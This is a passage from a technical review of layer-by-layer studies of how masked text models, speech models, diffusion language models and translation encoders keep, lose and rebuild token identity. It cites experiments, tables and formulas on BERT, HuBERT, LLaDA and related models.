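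As described earlier, Wettig and colleagues found the recovery in models with unchanged targets but not in one trained with mask symbols alone. Their curves for all four recipes match the predictions:

| Visible targets | Chance that a visible target is genuine | Information about the input token |
|---|---|---|
| None | No visible targets | Falls, with no recovery |
| Unchanged tokens | 1 | Falls, then recovers in the last few layers |
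| Random tokens | 0 | Falls faster, with no recovery |
| Both, as in BERT | p / (p + 1/V) | Falls, then recovers in the last few layers |

The recovery therefore depends on the unchanged targets, which make up only 1.5% of all positions in the original recipe.

Whether the mixture makes a better model is less clear. Devlin and colleagues compared several mixtures. When they fine-tuned the whole network, the choice of mixture barely changed accuracy on the inference test MNLI, which was 84.2 with the standard mixture and 84.3 with mask symbols alone. When they froze the network and used its last four layers as features for finding names in text, the standard mixture scored 94.9 and mask symbols alone scored 94.0.

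Most of that gap seems to come from having some loss at visible positions, whatever the correct answer there is, rather than from rebuilding token identity. In the same comparison, a model trained with 80% mask symbols, 20% random tokens and no unchanged ones scored 94.6, even though its training gave it no reason to reproduce a visible word. The differences are only a few tenths of a point, too small to rank the mixtures reliably.

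Later experiments disagree on whether the standard mixture helps. In fine-tuning tests by Wettig and colleagues, it did slightly worse than mask symbols alone on four of five tasks, and they recommend dropping it. Liao, Thulke and colleagues (2022), in *Mask More and Mask Later*, found the reverse. Their encoder receives only the visible tokens, and a small decoder, discarded before fine-tuning, adds the mask symbols and makes the predictions. In the better of their two versions, the standard mixture averaged 88.9 on three tasks, against 88.2 for mask symbols alone. Removing only the random tokens from the mixture gave about the same score, 89.0, while removing only the unchanged tokens gave the lowest, 87.9.

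The difference in design may explain the disagreement. In an ordinary masked model, the encoder has to predict the hidden words, so it gets plenty of direct training without visible targets. In the design by Liao and colleagues, the decoder does most of this prediction, and visible targets give the encoder a more direct signal about the tokens it processes.

### How much of the token remains in BERT

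The experiments by Brunner and colleagues on the published BERT suggest that most of the token's identity is never lost. As described earlier, looking up the nearest input embedding worked well up to layer 4 and then deteriorated, but a trained linear map recovered 93% of tokens from the last layer. The team trained and tested the map on different sentences, so it had not simply memorised the test examples. A non-linear network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was barely better than the linear map when both used cosine distance. After twelve layers, then, the identity is mostly still in a form that one matrix multiplication can extract. Cosine distance also worked better than ordinary distance, which led the team to conjecture that the identity lies mostly in a state's direction rather than its length.

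The most telling result comes from training the map on one layer and testing it on the others. A map trained on layer 1 did progressively worse at higher layers and recovered fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12. A map trained on layer 12 recovered 94% there and more at earlier layers, improving almost steadily towards the bottom.

The map from layer 12 also worked reasonably well in the middle layers, where it should have done badly if those layers had erased the token and the top layers had rebuilt it. The simplest explanation is that some directions in the residual stream hold the token's identity through all the layers, while others identify it at first but later encode context. The layer-12 map would have to rely on the lasting directions, while the layer-1 map can use both kinds.

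BERT also spreads information about a token to other positions. Brunner and colleagues trained further maps to recover the words up to three places to the left or right of a hidden state. These maps recovered some neighbours, but they worked much less well than the maps for the state's own token and got worse with distance and depth. A position could therefore regain its token from neighbouring positions, though the information there is apparently weak in the layers where reconstruction would need it.

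A further measurement seems at first to point the other way. The team took the gradient of each hidden state with respect to each input embedding, which indicates how strongly the state responds to a small change in that input. They then computed each input token's share of the total response:

cᵢⱼ = ‖∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂hⱼ/∂xₖ‖

where hⱼ is the hidden state at position j and xᵢ is the input embedding at position i. The median contribution of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the first three layers, a state's own token was always its largest contributor. By the sixth layer some other token contributed more in 18% of cases, and in the last two layers in 30%.

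These shares measure sensitivity, which isn't the same as information. The inputs averaged 58 tokens, so equal shares would be about 1.7% each, and even at the last layer a position's own token has roughly six times that. A small contribution can also identify a token if it always falls along the same directions. At every layer, the share of states with another token as their main contributor was larger than the share that the trained map failed to identify, so many tokens could still be identified even when another token contributed more.

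### Why the 2019 curve shows a dip

Using cluster and neighbour tests, Voita and colleagues found that token identity faded in the middle of a masked model and returned at the top. The BERT experiments showed it nearly intact throughout. The two studies differ more in their tests than in their models, which had six and twelve layers respectively.

One difference is that the only alternatives in the BERT test were the other tokens of the same input, so a correct match took about 6 bits of information, against almost 15 for the whole vocabulary. Suppose the state at "were" in "The dogs were loud" had kept only the information that the word is a form of "be". It would still find the right match, because no other word in the sentence fits that description. In the 2019 neighbour test, the alternatives would have included "is", "are" and "was", and the same state would have done little better than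 chance. A network could therefore lose information that separates similar words, causing a clear dip in the 2019 curve, and still score almost perfectly on the BERT test.

The other difference is the trained map, which can ignore the directions that hold the context. The 2019 tests didn't use one. The untrained lookup on BERT didn't either, and its results also deteriorated, so the two studies agree on this point.

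The 93% figure isn't a pure measure of word identity, because the input embeddings that Brunner and colleagues tried to match were sums of word, position and sentence-segment embeddings. A state that retained information about its position but not its word could in principle have been matched correctly. This is unlikely to explain most of the 93%, since the team cites earlier evidence that BERT loses much of its position information after layer 3.

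A small example shows that a token's identity can also survive when similar words are nearby. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) took a BERT fine-tuned to classify film reviews and, without training a map, searched the whole vocabulary for the entries nearest to the hidden state of "ashamed" in one review. The nearest entry was "ashamed" at every layer up to the ninth, usually followed by "embarrassed" and "shame". At layer 10 BERT's separator token was nearer, and in the last two layers "ashamed" was no longer among the five nearest entries. At the top layer, "scenery" was the nearest word for many positions in the review.

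One word can't overturn the averages, but this example shows that the untrained test can succeed well beyond layer 4. Fine-tuning probably contributes to the collapse at the end. This kind of review classifier bases its prediction on the special token at the start of the input, so its training doesn't reward keeping words readable at other positions in the last layer.

Conti and colleagues also replaced single tokens in 500 reviews with their closest neighbours in the embedding table and compared the states of the original and altered texts. The distance between these states grew at every layer except the last. The network therefore didn't erase the difference between two similar tokens, although the measurement can't show whether it stayed at the altered position or spread to others. Most of the replaced tokens were punctuation marks and numbers, because the team picked the replacements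 that moved the embeddings least.

The evidence suggests that BERT keeps the broad identity of nearly every token at every layer. It is less certain that fine distinctions survive the middle layers. A good test would be to train a map on layer 6 or 7 and make it choose among "is", "are", "was" and "were".

### The prediction head

Part of the rebuilding may happen after the last layer. The standard output stage of a masked model, known as the prediction head, has two fully connected layers, as Liao and colleagues describe. The second of these reuses the table of input embeddings. If h is the vector that reaches it and eₓ is the embedding of token x, the model's probability for x is

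P(x) = exp(eₓ · h) / Σ_y exp(e_y · h)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probability is high when h points in the direction of eₓ. To reproduce a visible token, the model therefore has to turn the vector back towards the embedding from which the position started. In a model with a shared embedding table, "reconstruction" is an almost literal description.

However, the head's first layer computes h from the last hidden state, so it can do part of the conversion. The state after layer 12 only has to hold the token's identity in a form that this layer can convert, and it need not lie near the token's embedding.

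This would explain why the untrained lookup did badly on BERT's last layer and the linear map did well, because a trained linear map works much like the first layer of the head. It may also help explain why the 2025 measurements of RoBERTa-large, a masked model trained with BERT's recipe, showed no late rise in token information. If the head amplifies the token signal, that signal can be weak in the last hidden state. In a model without that intermediate layer, the top Transformer layers would have to do the whole conversion, and the recovery would be easier to see.

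The map trained on layer 11 did much worse when Brunner and colleagues applied it to layer 12, which suggests that the states change abruptly between the two. They attribute the change to BERT's second training task, in which the model judges whether one passage follows another and needs only the last layer's state for the special first token. The change could also come from preparing the states for the prediction head. Running the same lookup on the states before and after the head's first layer would show how much of the reconstruction takes place there.

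The model seems to gather most of its information about a word from the context long before the top layers. Liao and colleagues applied the 2019 cluster method to masked positions, where all information about the original word has to come from the context. In an ordinary 24-layer model, most of that information had arrived after the first few layers, and the rest accumulated gradually. In the models that add the mask symbols later, one decoder layer was enough to reach a similar level. If visible positions gather context just as quickly, the late recovery of identity looks more like converting existing information into the form the output requires than gathering more from neighbouring positions.

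### Dimensions reserved for the mask symbol

The mask symbol affects visible tokens in another way, by taking up part of the space in which the network could represent them. Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, passed 5 million tokens of text through the 12-layer RoBERTa-base twice, once with 15% of the tokens masked and once intact. For every layer, they computed how many directions account for 90% of the variation among the hidden states. With σ₁, σ₂ and so on for the singular values of the matrix of states, in descending order, and d for the number of dimensions, this effective rank is

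the smallest k for which Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ σᵢ² / Σᵢ₌₁ᵈ σᵢ² ≥ 0.9

The effective rank was generally lower for the intact text than for the masked text, and the gap was larger in the deeper layers. Meng and colleagues conclude that the network uses some of its 768 dimensions only for mask symbols, so those dimensions go unused when the input contains only real words. The effective rank of the masked positions alone rose steeply with depth. These positions differ only in their position embeddings at the input, but at the output they must support predictions of thousands of different words.

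They also offer a proof that some layer must represent masked positions in directions that real tokens don't use. Suppose that at every layer the masked states were combinations of the real ones. Self-attention would then drive all of the states towards a single direction over successive layers, and the masked positions could never become varied enough to predict different words. The proof leaves out the feed-forward parts and the residual connections. Residual connections carry a token's identity up through the network, so a proof without them is weak evidence about how a real Transformer represents its tokens. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the measurements, but effective rank measures only variation, and a direction with very little variation can still help to distinguish one word from another.

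To free the reserved dimensions, Meng and colleagues removed the mask symbol from the encoder. In their model, MAE-LM, as in the one by Liao and colleagues, the encoder processes only visible tokens. A four-layer decoder, discarded after pretraining, receives the mask symbols and predicts the missing words. The gap in effective rank closed, and the advantage over an ordinary masked model persisted during fine-tuning. MAE-LM averaged 86.1 on the eight GLUE language-understanding tasks, compared with 85.2 for a RoBERTa that the team had trained on the same data. On the question-answering test SQuAD 2.0, MAE-LM gave exactly correct answers 81.1% of the time, compared with 78.3% for the RoBERTa.

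Variants of the design help to identify the cause of the improvement:

| Treatment of masked positions | GLUE average |
|---|---|
| Mask symbols in the encoder, no decoder (the ordinary design) | 85.2 |
| Mask symbols in the encoder, decoder added | 85.1 |
| Random real tokens in place of mask symbols | 85.1 |
| Mask symbols in the encoder, but the decoder replaces their states with fresh mask symbols | 85.9 |
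| No masked positions in the encoder (MAE-LM) | 86.1 |

In the fourth row, the encoder still processes mask symbols, but the decoder throws away what the encoder computed at those positions and starts again. This gains 0.7 points, compared with 0.9 for removing the symbols altogether. The mere presence of the symbol therefore seems to do little harm. Most of the harm comes from training the encoder's states at masked positions to hold predictions, which makes the prediction role and the state role conflict within one set of dimensions.

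Both designs work best with small decoders. Meng and colleagues scored highest with four layers and clearly lower, at 84.8, with six. Liao and colleagues did best with two or four layers and worst with eight, which they attribute to discarding more trained weights. At a masking rate of 40%, their two-layer version matched an ordinary masked model on GLUE, at 85.0, with about a quarter less computation. A few layers are evidently enough to turn context into word predictions, and an encoder can work without them afterwards. This supports the earlier finding that a masked model's reconstruction phase contributes little to its usefulness for other tasks.

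MAE-LM's encoder makes no predictions itself, so its hidden states have only the state role. If the prediction role displaces a token's identity, that identity should dip less in this encoder than in BERT, or not at all. Meng and colleagues measured only the effective rank, which can't test this, because the additional dimensions could just as well hold more context as a clearer record of the token.

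## Speech and diffusion models that fill in masked input

In BERT, the identity of visible tokens recovers near the output because a few of the training targets are visible tokens. If the target determines what the top layers contain, changing the target should change those layers. Speech models are one test of this, because researchers have used different targets to train similar networks to fill gaps in audio. Masked diffusion language models, which write text by filling in mask symbols, are another, because their loss never covers a visible token.

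### How speech models are trained

Speech has no fixed vocabulary, so it has no exact counterpart to token identity. The speech model wav2vec 2.0 uses seven convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring stretches of the signal, to turn the raw waveform into about 50 vectors per second. These vectors are called local features because each describes only about 25 milliseconds of sound. They enter a stack of 12 or 24 Transformer layers, as token embeddings do in a text model. Unlike an embedding, which identifies its token, a local feature records how a moment sounded, including the speaker's voice and any background noise. The network still has to compute which speech sound or word it belongs to.

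Training hides some stretches of the local features from the Transformer. At each hidden position t, the output cₜ has to pick out the true features qₜ, in a discretised form, from a set that also contains distractors from elsewhere in the recording. The loss is

−log [ exp(sim(cₜ, qₜ)/κ) / Σ_q exp(sim(cₜ, q)/κ) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity, κ is a constant and the sum runs over the true features and the distractors. This is called a contrastive loss, and it applies only at hidden positions.

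HuBERT, a related model, replaces the contrastive task with classification. Its training runs in rounds:

1. Describe each moment of audio with standard acoustic measurements, known as MFCCs, and group these descriptions with k-means. Each group number becomes a label.
2. Hide parts of the audio and train the network to predict the labels of the hidden parts.
3. Take the hidden states from a middle layer of the trained network (the sixth), group those with k-means, and train again on the new labels.

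The first round's targets therefore describe sound, while those of the second come from states that already include context.

### A fall and a rise in similarity to the input

Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, compared each Transformer layer of wav2vec 2.0 with the local features of the same moments. They used 150,000 moments of read English speech with nothing hidden, and measured similarity with the same weighted canonical correlation as the 2019 experiment. Similarity to the input fell from layer to layer, then rose again in the higher layers. The similarity curves varied by less than 0.02 between samples, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Pasad and colleagues call this fall and rise autoencoder-style behaviour, after networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, and liken it to context encoding and reconstruction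 in masked text models.

The fall in canonical correlation is stronger evidence of change than the dip in the 2019 cluster curve, because added context alone could produce that dip. If a linear map could still recover all the local features from a layer, the correlation score would be 1 no matter how much context the layer had added. This holds when the layer has at least as many dimensions as the local features, as it does in wav2vec 2.0. The fall therefore means that a linear map must no longer be able to recover some acoustic detail from the state at its own position.

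That detail does not necessarily include which sound or word is present. In the 24-layer model trained on 60,000 hours of audio, similarity to the local features dipped around layers 13 to 17. Information about word identity was high in layers 12 to 18, and similarity to GloVe vectors, which represent word meanings, peaked at layers 14 to 16. Information about individual speech sounds peaked around layer 11 and again at layers 18 and 19, dropping in between. The middle layers evidently replaced some information about the sound with information about the words.

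The later rise is harder to explain because Pasad and colleagues measured visible audio, while the loss of wav2vec 2.0 applies only to hidden audio. Training therefore never rewarded the top layers for reproducing a visible sound. In masked text models, Wettig and colleagues found no recovery when the loss covered only mask symbols. The most likely explanation for the rise in wav2vec 2.0 is that the same weights process visible and hidden positions. The upper layers learn to convert information about a hidden moment into a description of its sound, and they apply the same conversion to visible moments, where they have more information. If so, the text model may also have converted its visible tokens in a way that the cluster estimate missed, though nobody has checked this.

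At least one of the last two layers usually broke the rising trend, which fits the explanation. When Pasad and colleagues hid parts of the audio and measured only those parts, the trend no longer broke, and the last two layers contained more information about sounds and words. Training doesn't use the last layer's output at visible positions, so its behaviour there can drift. The team also links the break to the training objective but leaves the exact relationship open.

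Fine-tuning for speech recognition, where the model has to output the letters of the spoken words, changed the upper layers most. The deeper layers now moved further away from the input instead of returning towards it, and information about word identity increased in layers 19 to 24. The architecture and starting weights stayed the same, so the new task must have caused the change.

If the top layers of wav2vec 2.0 had specialised in describing sound, they might be a poor starting point for recognising words. Resetting the top three of its 12 layers to random values before fine-tuning on ten minutes of labelled speech lowered the word error rate on clean recordings from 49.0% to 44.1%. The benefit was small with more labelled data. Resetting one layer lowered the error from 20.3% to 19.8% with one hour and from 11.3% to 10.9% with ten hours.

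### Eleven models and their targets

*Comparative Layer-wise Analysis of Self-supervised Speech Models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) extended the comparison to eleven trained models and added networks with random weights.

| Training target | Models | Fall and rise in similarity to the input |
|---|---|---|
| Local features | wav2vec 2.0, XLSR-53, FaST-VGS+ | Strong |
| Groups of states from a middle layer | HuBERT, WavLM, AV-HuBERT | Weaker |
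| Matching images, with no masked prediction | FaST-VGS | Present |
| None (random weights) | Untrained networks | Absent, with little change across layers |

The untrained networks rule out the architecture alone as the cause. The first two rows suggest that the top layers become more like whatever the model has to predict. When the targets are local features, the top layers become more like the input again. There is less reason to expect this in models with middle-layer targets, where information about speech sounds and words was also concentrated in higher layers.

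FaST-VGS doesn't fit, and Pasad and colleagues don't explain why. It may have kept some of wav2vec 2.0's pattern, because its designers built it from eight layers of a trained wav2vec 2.0 and then trained it on the image task. The models also differ in training data, size and form of loss, so the table shows only an association between target and pattern. An experiment is needed to establish the cause.

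### Changing HuBERT's targets

HuBERT's training rounds use the same architecture and the same kind of loss but different targets, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the target. Vielzeuf (2024), in *Investigating the 'Autoencoder Behavior' in Speech Self-Supervised Models*, tracked how much information about words each layer held during training. In the first round, which used acoustic targets, HuBERT behaved like wav2vec 2.0 and held less word information in the top layers than in the middle. In the second round, which used targets from the middle layer, the upper layers held more word information than before.

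These results help separate the effect of the target's content from the effect of the loss's form. First-round HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 showed similar patterns despite having different losses, and both have similar, sound-based targets. The patterns differed between the two rounds of HuBERT, which use the same loss but different targets. Pasad and colleagues had suspected in 2022 that the layer supplying the target mattered more than the form of the loss.

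Vielzeuf then replaced HuBERT's two rounds with ten without changing the total number of training steps. In the "progressive" version, each round was longer than the one before, and the targets came from gradually higher layers. The layer with the most word information moved from the ninth to the eleventh of twelve. The best layer for recognising a speaker's intention shifted similarly.

The gains in speech recognition were small. After fine-tuning on ten hours of speech, the error rate on clean test recordings was 4.1% for the progressive version and 4.4% for Vielzeuf's reproduction of the original (margin of error 4.05% to 4.77%). A version with ten rounds of equal length did worse, at 5.5%, so extra rounds don't help by themselves. Vielzeuf attributes the higher error rate to too much time on the early targets. Another version, which also increased the number of groups from round to round,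 matched the original's accuracy on development recordings in 847 GPU hours instead of 1,900.

This work tests the effect of the objective better than the 2019 comparison in one respect, because the 2019 models differed in more than their targets, whereas all the HuBERT models attend in both directions and fill in hidden audio. However, the progressive version changed the number of rounds, their length and the source of the targets together, and in standard HuBERT the second round is longer than the first. Vielzeuf also measured information about words, which can increase in the top layers without those layers becoming more or less similar to the input. The study therefore gives good evidence that the target affects which layers hold high-level information, but only indirect evidence about the return to the input. A cleaner test would train HuBERT twice, with the same number of steps and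 groups, and change only the layer used to form the groups.

### What diffusion training implies for visible tokens

A masked diffusion language model starts generating from a row of mask symbols and replaces them with words over many passes. To train it, a procedure draws a masking rate t between 0 and 1, masks each token with that probability, and has the model predict the originals. BERT masks 12% of positions, while here the average is half. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, give the loss as

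L = E [ (1/t) Σᵢ 1[position i is masked] · (−log p(xᵢ | masked text)) ]

where E is the average over texts, rates and choices of mask, and the bracket limits the loss to masked positions. Dividing by t compensates for the smaller number of masked positions at low rates, so lightly and heavily masked texts get about the same total weight.

Suppose the input is "The dogs were" followed by a mask symbol. The loss depends only on the prediction at the mask, where the answer is "loud". The word "were" affects that prediction only through attention, which never reads the last layer's output. If hᵢᴺ is the state of a visible token after the last of N layers, then

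∂L/∂hᵢᴺ = 0

The hidden state at a visible token has only the state role, and in the last layer it has no role. Training therefore rewards the lower layers for keeping "were" in whatever form helps to predict "loud", but never rewards the top layer for rebuilding the word. It also doesn't train the network to check visible tokens for errors, because the procedure inserts no random tokens. *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026) points out the resulting weakness in generation. Once the model has filled in a wrong word, ordinary decoding leaves it there, and the model hasn't been directly trained to correct it.

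The derivation doesn't imply that a token's identity is lost in the top layers. Every position is sometimes masked, so the upper layers learn to turn whatever a state contains into a prediction of its token. The same weights might well produce "were" when applied to the state at "were". Identity can be recovered this way as a side effect, as seems to happen in wav2vec 2.0, but the loss doesn't require it.

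In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested what diffusion language models output at visible positions. They replaced one token in each working program and recorded the probability that the model gave to each visible token. A model that only copied its input would give high probabilities to correct and incorrect tokens alike. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch by diffusion, gave the correct tokens a probability 0.235 higher on average than the incorrect ones, so it wasn't just copying. But the incorrect token was the least probable in only 18% of the programs.

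The team then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model for another 2,000 steps with each of two objectives, using the same data and computation. One was the ordinary loss. The other added random errors among the visible tokens and an extra loss on those errors. The extra loss widened the gap between correct and incorrect tokens in 14 of 15 test conditions. In small models trained from scratch on Sudoku, the average probability of a correct entry was 8.2 times that of an incorrect one with the ordinary loss and more than 10,000 times with the extra loss. This is direct evidence that a loss on visible positions changes the output there, but Zhang and colleagues didn't trace the change through the layers.

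### Similar layers and inherited habits

Most layer-by-layer work on diffusion models measures how much each layer changes the states. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) compared LLaDA with Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model, and Dream, a diffusion model initialized from Qwen2.5's weights. They computed the cosine similarity between the states entering and leaving each layer.

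In LLaDA, the similarity stayed above 0.95 from layer 1 to layer 13 and was lowest in layers 24 to 31. Qwen2.5 had no such plateau, and its similarity dropped in places as early as layers 2 to 6. Dream closely matched Qwen2.5 despite its diffusion training. The states of neighbouring tokens were also very similar in the lower half of LLaDA, while in Dream and Qwen2.5 they changed considerably from one token to the next at every depth.

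Goel and colleagues then tested whether similar layers were redundant by skipping those with the highest similarity, but never two in a row. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each model kept, averaged over two mathematics and two programming tests.

| Model | 2 layers skipped | 4 layers skipped | 6 layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, instruction-tuned | 102% | 93% | 92% |
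| Dream, base version | 78% | 65% | 17% |
| Dream, instruction-tuned | 85% | 29% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 85% | 43% | 5% |

LLaDA clearly tolerates skipped layers better, although it has 32 layers and the others have 28. Goel and colleagues suggest that diffusion training made Dream somewhat more tolerant than Qwen2.5, but only the base version supports this. With four layers skipped, the instruction-tuned Dream did worse than the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5.

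Redundancy also depends on which layers are removed. In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested LLaDA on ten mathematics problems with different layers removed. The full model solved 70% of the problems, and removing a single layer reduced this to 60.9% on average. The model solved 0% without layers 1 to 4, 30% without layers 15 to 18, and 10% without layers 29 to 32. Ten problems are too few for precise figures, but the drop to 0% is hard to dismiss as noise. The first attention step was especially important, so the redundancy in LLaDA's lower half doesn't extend to its first layers.

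Comparing Dream with Qwen2.5 is more informative about objectives than the comparison with LLaDA, which also differs in architecture and training data. If the current objective alone shaped the layers, Dream should resemble LLaDA. Its resemblance to Qwen2.5 suggests that later training can leave much of the earlier organisation in place, as may have happened in FaST-VGS. Part of Dream's left-to-right behaviour is also built in, because Dream keeps a one-position offset in its predictions, so the state at one position predicts the token at the next (*Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). In "The dogs were" followed by a mask, the state at the visible word "were" predicts "loud". The derivation above therefore needs a correction for Dream, because a visible token just before a mask does have a prediction role.

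None of these similarity measurements shows whether token identity survives. Suppose a state consists of a component of length 10 that all tokens share and a component of length 1, at right angles to it, that identifies the token. A layer that deletes the second component erases the token's identity, yet the cosine similarity between its input and output is 10/√101, or about 0.995. A layer that rotates the whole space can reduce the similarity to zero without losing any information. LLaDA's plateau at 0.95 could therefore occur whether token identity is kept or lost. Similarity between neighbouring states is also hard to interpret, because many of LLaDA's positions hold the same mask symbol during generation, and that alone would make their states similar. Goel and colleagues themselves note that cosine similarity doesn't characterise the information in a representation.

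### Direct readings of the token

A more direct test applies a model's own output stage to its intermediate states and checks which token comes out. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) applied this test to four diffusion models as the models generated text. In MDLM, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, the test identified more than 80% of visible tokens from the sixth layer onwards. At positions still masked, the token read from the last layer matched the eventual token 3.6% of the time at the start of generation and 53.1% at the end.

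The result shows that visible tokens are readable in the upper half of MDLM, even though its loss never covered them, and there is no sign that their identity disappears in the later layers. The 80% figure is less certain. At the last generation step, when few positions should still be masked, agreement over all positions was only 54.9% at block 5 and reached 86.9% at the top, so the figure probably doesn't hold at every step.

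Reading a state through the model's output stage can badly underestimate what the state contains. After MDLM's first block, agreement at the last step was only 20.9%, although a single block is unlikely to have erased most of the tokens. The output stage is suited to the form states have at the top of the model, and lower layers use a different form. MDLM's output stage also adjusts for the current amount of masking. When Zhou and colleagues left out this adjustment and compared the states directly with the output table, the highest agreement anywhere in the model was about 8% instead of 87%.

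In LLaDA, Zhong and colleagues likewise found that the readings improved with depth at both visible and masked positions. At visible positions, the improvement shows only that the states move into a form the output stage can use. It is not evidence that the model reconstructs the token, because the token was already present at the input, where the reading was poor.

The reading at visible positions can also fail. In Dream, agreement at these positions reached 97.6% halfway through generation but dropped to 66.4% at the last step, when almost nothing was masked. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to inputs unlike those in training. The derivation suggests a related reason, which is that when nearly every token is visible, few of the outputs are of the kind that the training loss covered.

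Trained probes avoid the problem of form, but existing ones examine only masked positions. In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) trained linear probes on the last layer of LLaDA to predict the exact token behind each mask. Accuracy rose only from 13.4% at the start of generation to 15.5% at the end, while accuracy for the part of speech rose from 57.9% to 60.2%. A third of the test tokens never appeared in the probe's training data, which lowered the exact-token accuracy. Because the probe tests how well the model guesses missing words, it does not show whether the model keeps the identity of visible ones. The hidden-state probe in *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) is also limited to masked positions.

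No one seems to have trained a probe on visible tokens at every layer of a diffusion model yet, though suitable models exist. For *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Vicentino trained a left-to-right model and a diffusion model, each with 12 layers, on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories, and released both. The models differ in the direction of attention and in size (124 and 163 million parameters), so a difference between them would be as hard to attribute as in 2019. But a probe of the diffusion model alone could test the derivation. Words such as "is" and "was" should remain distinguishable up to the second-to-last layer wherever the difference helps to predict their neighbours, and the last layer is the only one where training does not constrain whether they stay distinguishable.

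## Translation encoders: why the source word stays readable

In a translation model, the decoder uses the encoder's top-layer output at every position and has no other access to the source sentence, whereas a masked diffusion model doesn't use its top layer's output at visible positions. That dependence on the top layer probably explains why the translation encoder in the 2019 experiment kept more of its input tokens' identity than the left-to-right model did.

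### What the decoder needs from the encoder

Each decoder layer reads the encoder through cross-attention, which works like self-attention except that the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values from the encoder. If s is the decoder's current state and hᵢ is the encoder's top-layer state for source token i, the weight on that token is

aᵢ = exp(W_Q s · W_K hᵢ / √d) / Σₖ exp(W_Q s · W_K hₖ / √d)

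where W_Q and W_K are learned matrices and d is the number of dimensions in the query. The decoder then adds the weighted values, Σᵢ aᵢ W_V hᵢ, to its own state. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) uses this structure to split the result into a contribution from each source token and one from the translation so far.

Suppose the decoder is translating "The dogs were loud" and has already produced "Die Hunde". The next word could be "sind" (are) or "waren" (were). The German words so far show that the verb is plural but not which tense it takes, so the decoder has to get the tense from the encoder, most directly from the state at "were". Training therefore favors an encoder that keeps "were" distinct from "are" up to the last layer. Keeping "were" distinct from "was" matters less here, because "Hunde" is already plural. The encoder doesn't need to separate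 two English words that always have the same German translation. If this is right, token identity should fade a little, as it did in the 2019 measurements.

*Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (Tang, Sennrich and Nivre, 2019) tested a translation model without an encoder, in which the decoder attended directly to the source embeddings. From Finnish to English, this model scored 15.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. A model with one encoder layer scored 17.6, and one with six scored 18.9. The decoder can evidently combine the source words into a context by itself, though less well than with an encoder. Removing the source positions as well lowered the score of the model without an encoder to 7.1. That fits the 2019 finding that the translation encoder preserved position better than either language model.

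### Earlier evidence from recurrent networks

Before the Transformer, most translation encoders were recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and update a hidden state. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained two-layer recurrent networks on four tasks: next-word prediction, translation into German, reproduction of the input sentence (autoencoding) and prediction of a neighbouring sentence (skip-thought). They also trained a classifier to identify nearby words from a hidden state, choosing among about 1,000 words of medium frequency. The classifier was more accurate on networks with random weights than on any of the trained networks.

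The parallel Voita and colleagues drew with their own curves is loose, because the classifier had to name a neighbouring word, not the word at the state's own position. The autoencoders also complicate their explanation that training makes a network drop parts of its input. One autoencoder passed the whole sentence to its decoder through the encoder's final states and reproduced it almost perfectly, so the encoder can't have lost many words. Yet its states also did worse than random ones in the test, apparently because training had moved the information elsewhere or made it harder to read.

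Zhang and Bowman's part-of-speech results show more about the decoder's influence. They trained each encoder once with a decoder that could attend to every position and once with a decoder that received only the final states. The table gives the accuracy of part-of-speech classifiers for networks trained on 5 million sentences.

| Task | Attention to every position | Layer 1 | Layer 2 (top) |
|---|---|---|---|
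| Translation | Yes | 95.9 | 96.0 |
| Translation | No | 95.8 | 92.9 |
| Autoencoding | Yes | 91.8 | 88.1 |
| Autoencoding | No | 92.1 | 70.7 |
| Skip-thought | Yes | 92.2 | 76.4 |
| Skip-thought | No | 94.3 | 86.1 |

In translation and autoencoding, removing attention hardly affected how well part of speech could be predicted from the first layer, but it made the top layer worse. In skip-thought, the top layer did better without attention. This difference makes sense if attention preserves information about a word only when the decoder has to translate or reproduce that word, since a skip-thought decoder writes a different sentence. Part of speech is only one aspect of a word, but unlike the 2019 experiment, this comparison changes how the decoder reads the encoder while keeping the training task the same.

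*Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax* (Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer, 2018) tested how well four-layer recurrent networks represent the phrases around a word. In "The dogs were loud", the smallest phrase containing "dogs" is "The dogs", so the word's parent label is "noun phrase". The next phrase up is the whole sentence, so its grandparent label is "sentence". The table shows the percentage of labels that a classifier predicted correctly from each layer.

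| Label | Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Language model | 90.9 | 93.6 | 93.0 | 91.7 |
| Part of speech | Translation encoder | 92.7 | 92.0 | 91.9 | 92.0 |
| Parent | Language model | 87.2 | 92.3 | 91.4 | 90.0 |
| Parent | Translation encoder | 89.8 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| Grandparent | Language model | 62.5 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 71.9 |
| Grandparent | Translation encoder | 70.7 | 73.1 | 75.7 | 77.8 |
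| Great-grandparent | Language model | 47.0 | 64.2 | 63.0 | 59.7 |
| Great-grandparent | Translation encoder | 56.3 | 59.1 | 63.0 | 67.5 |

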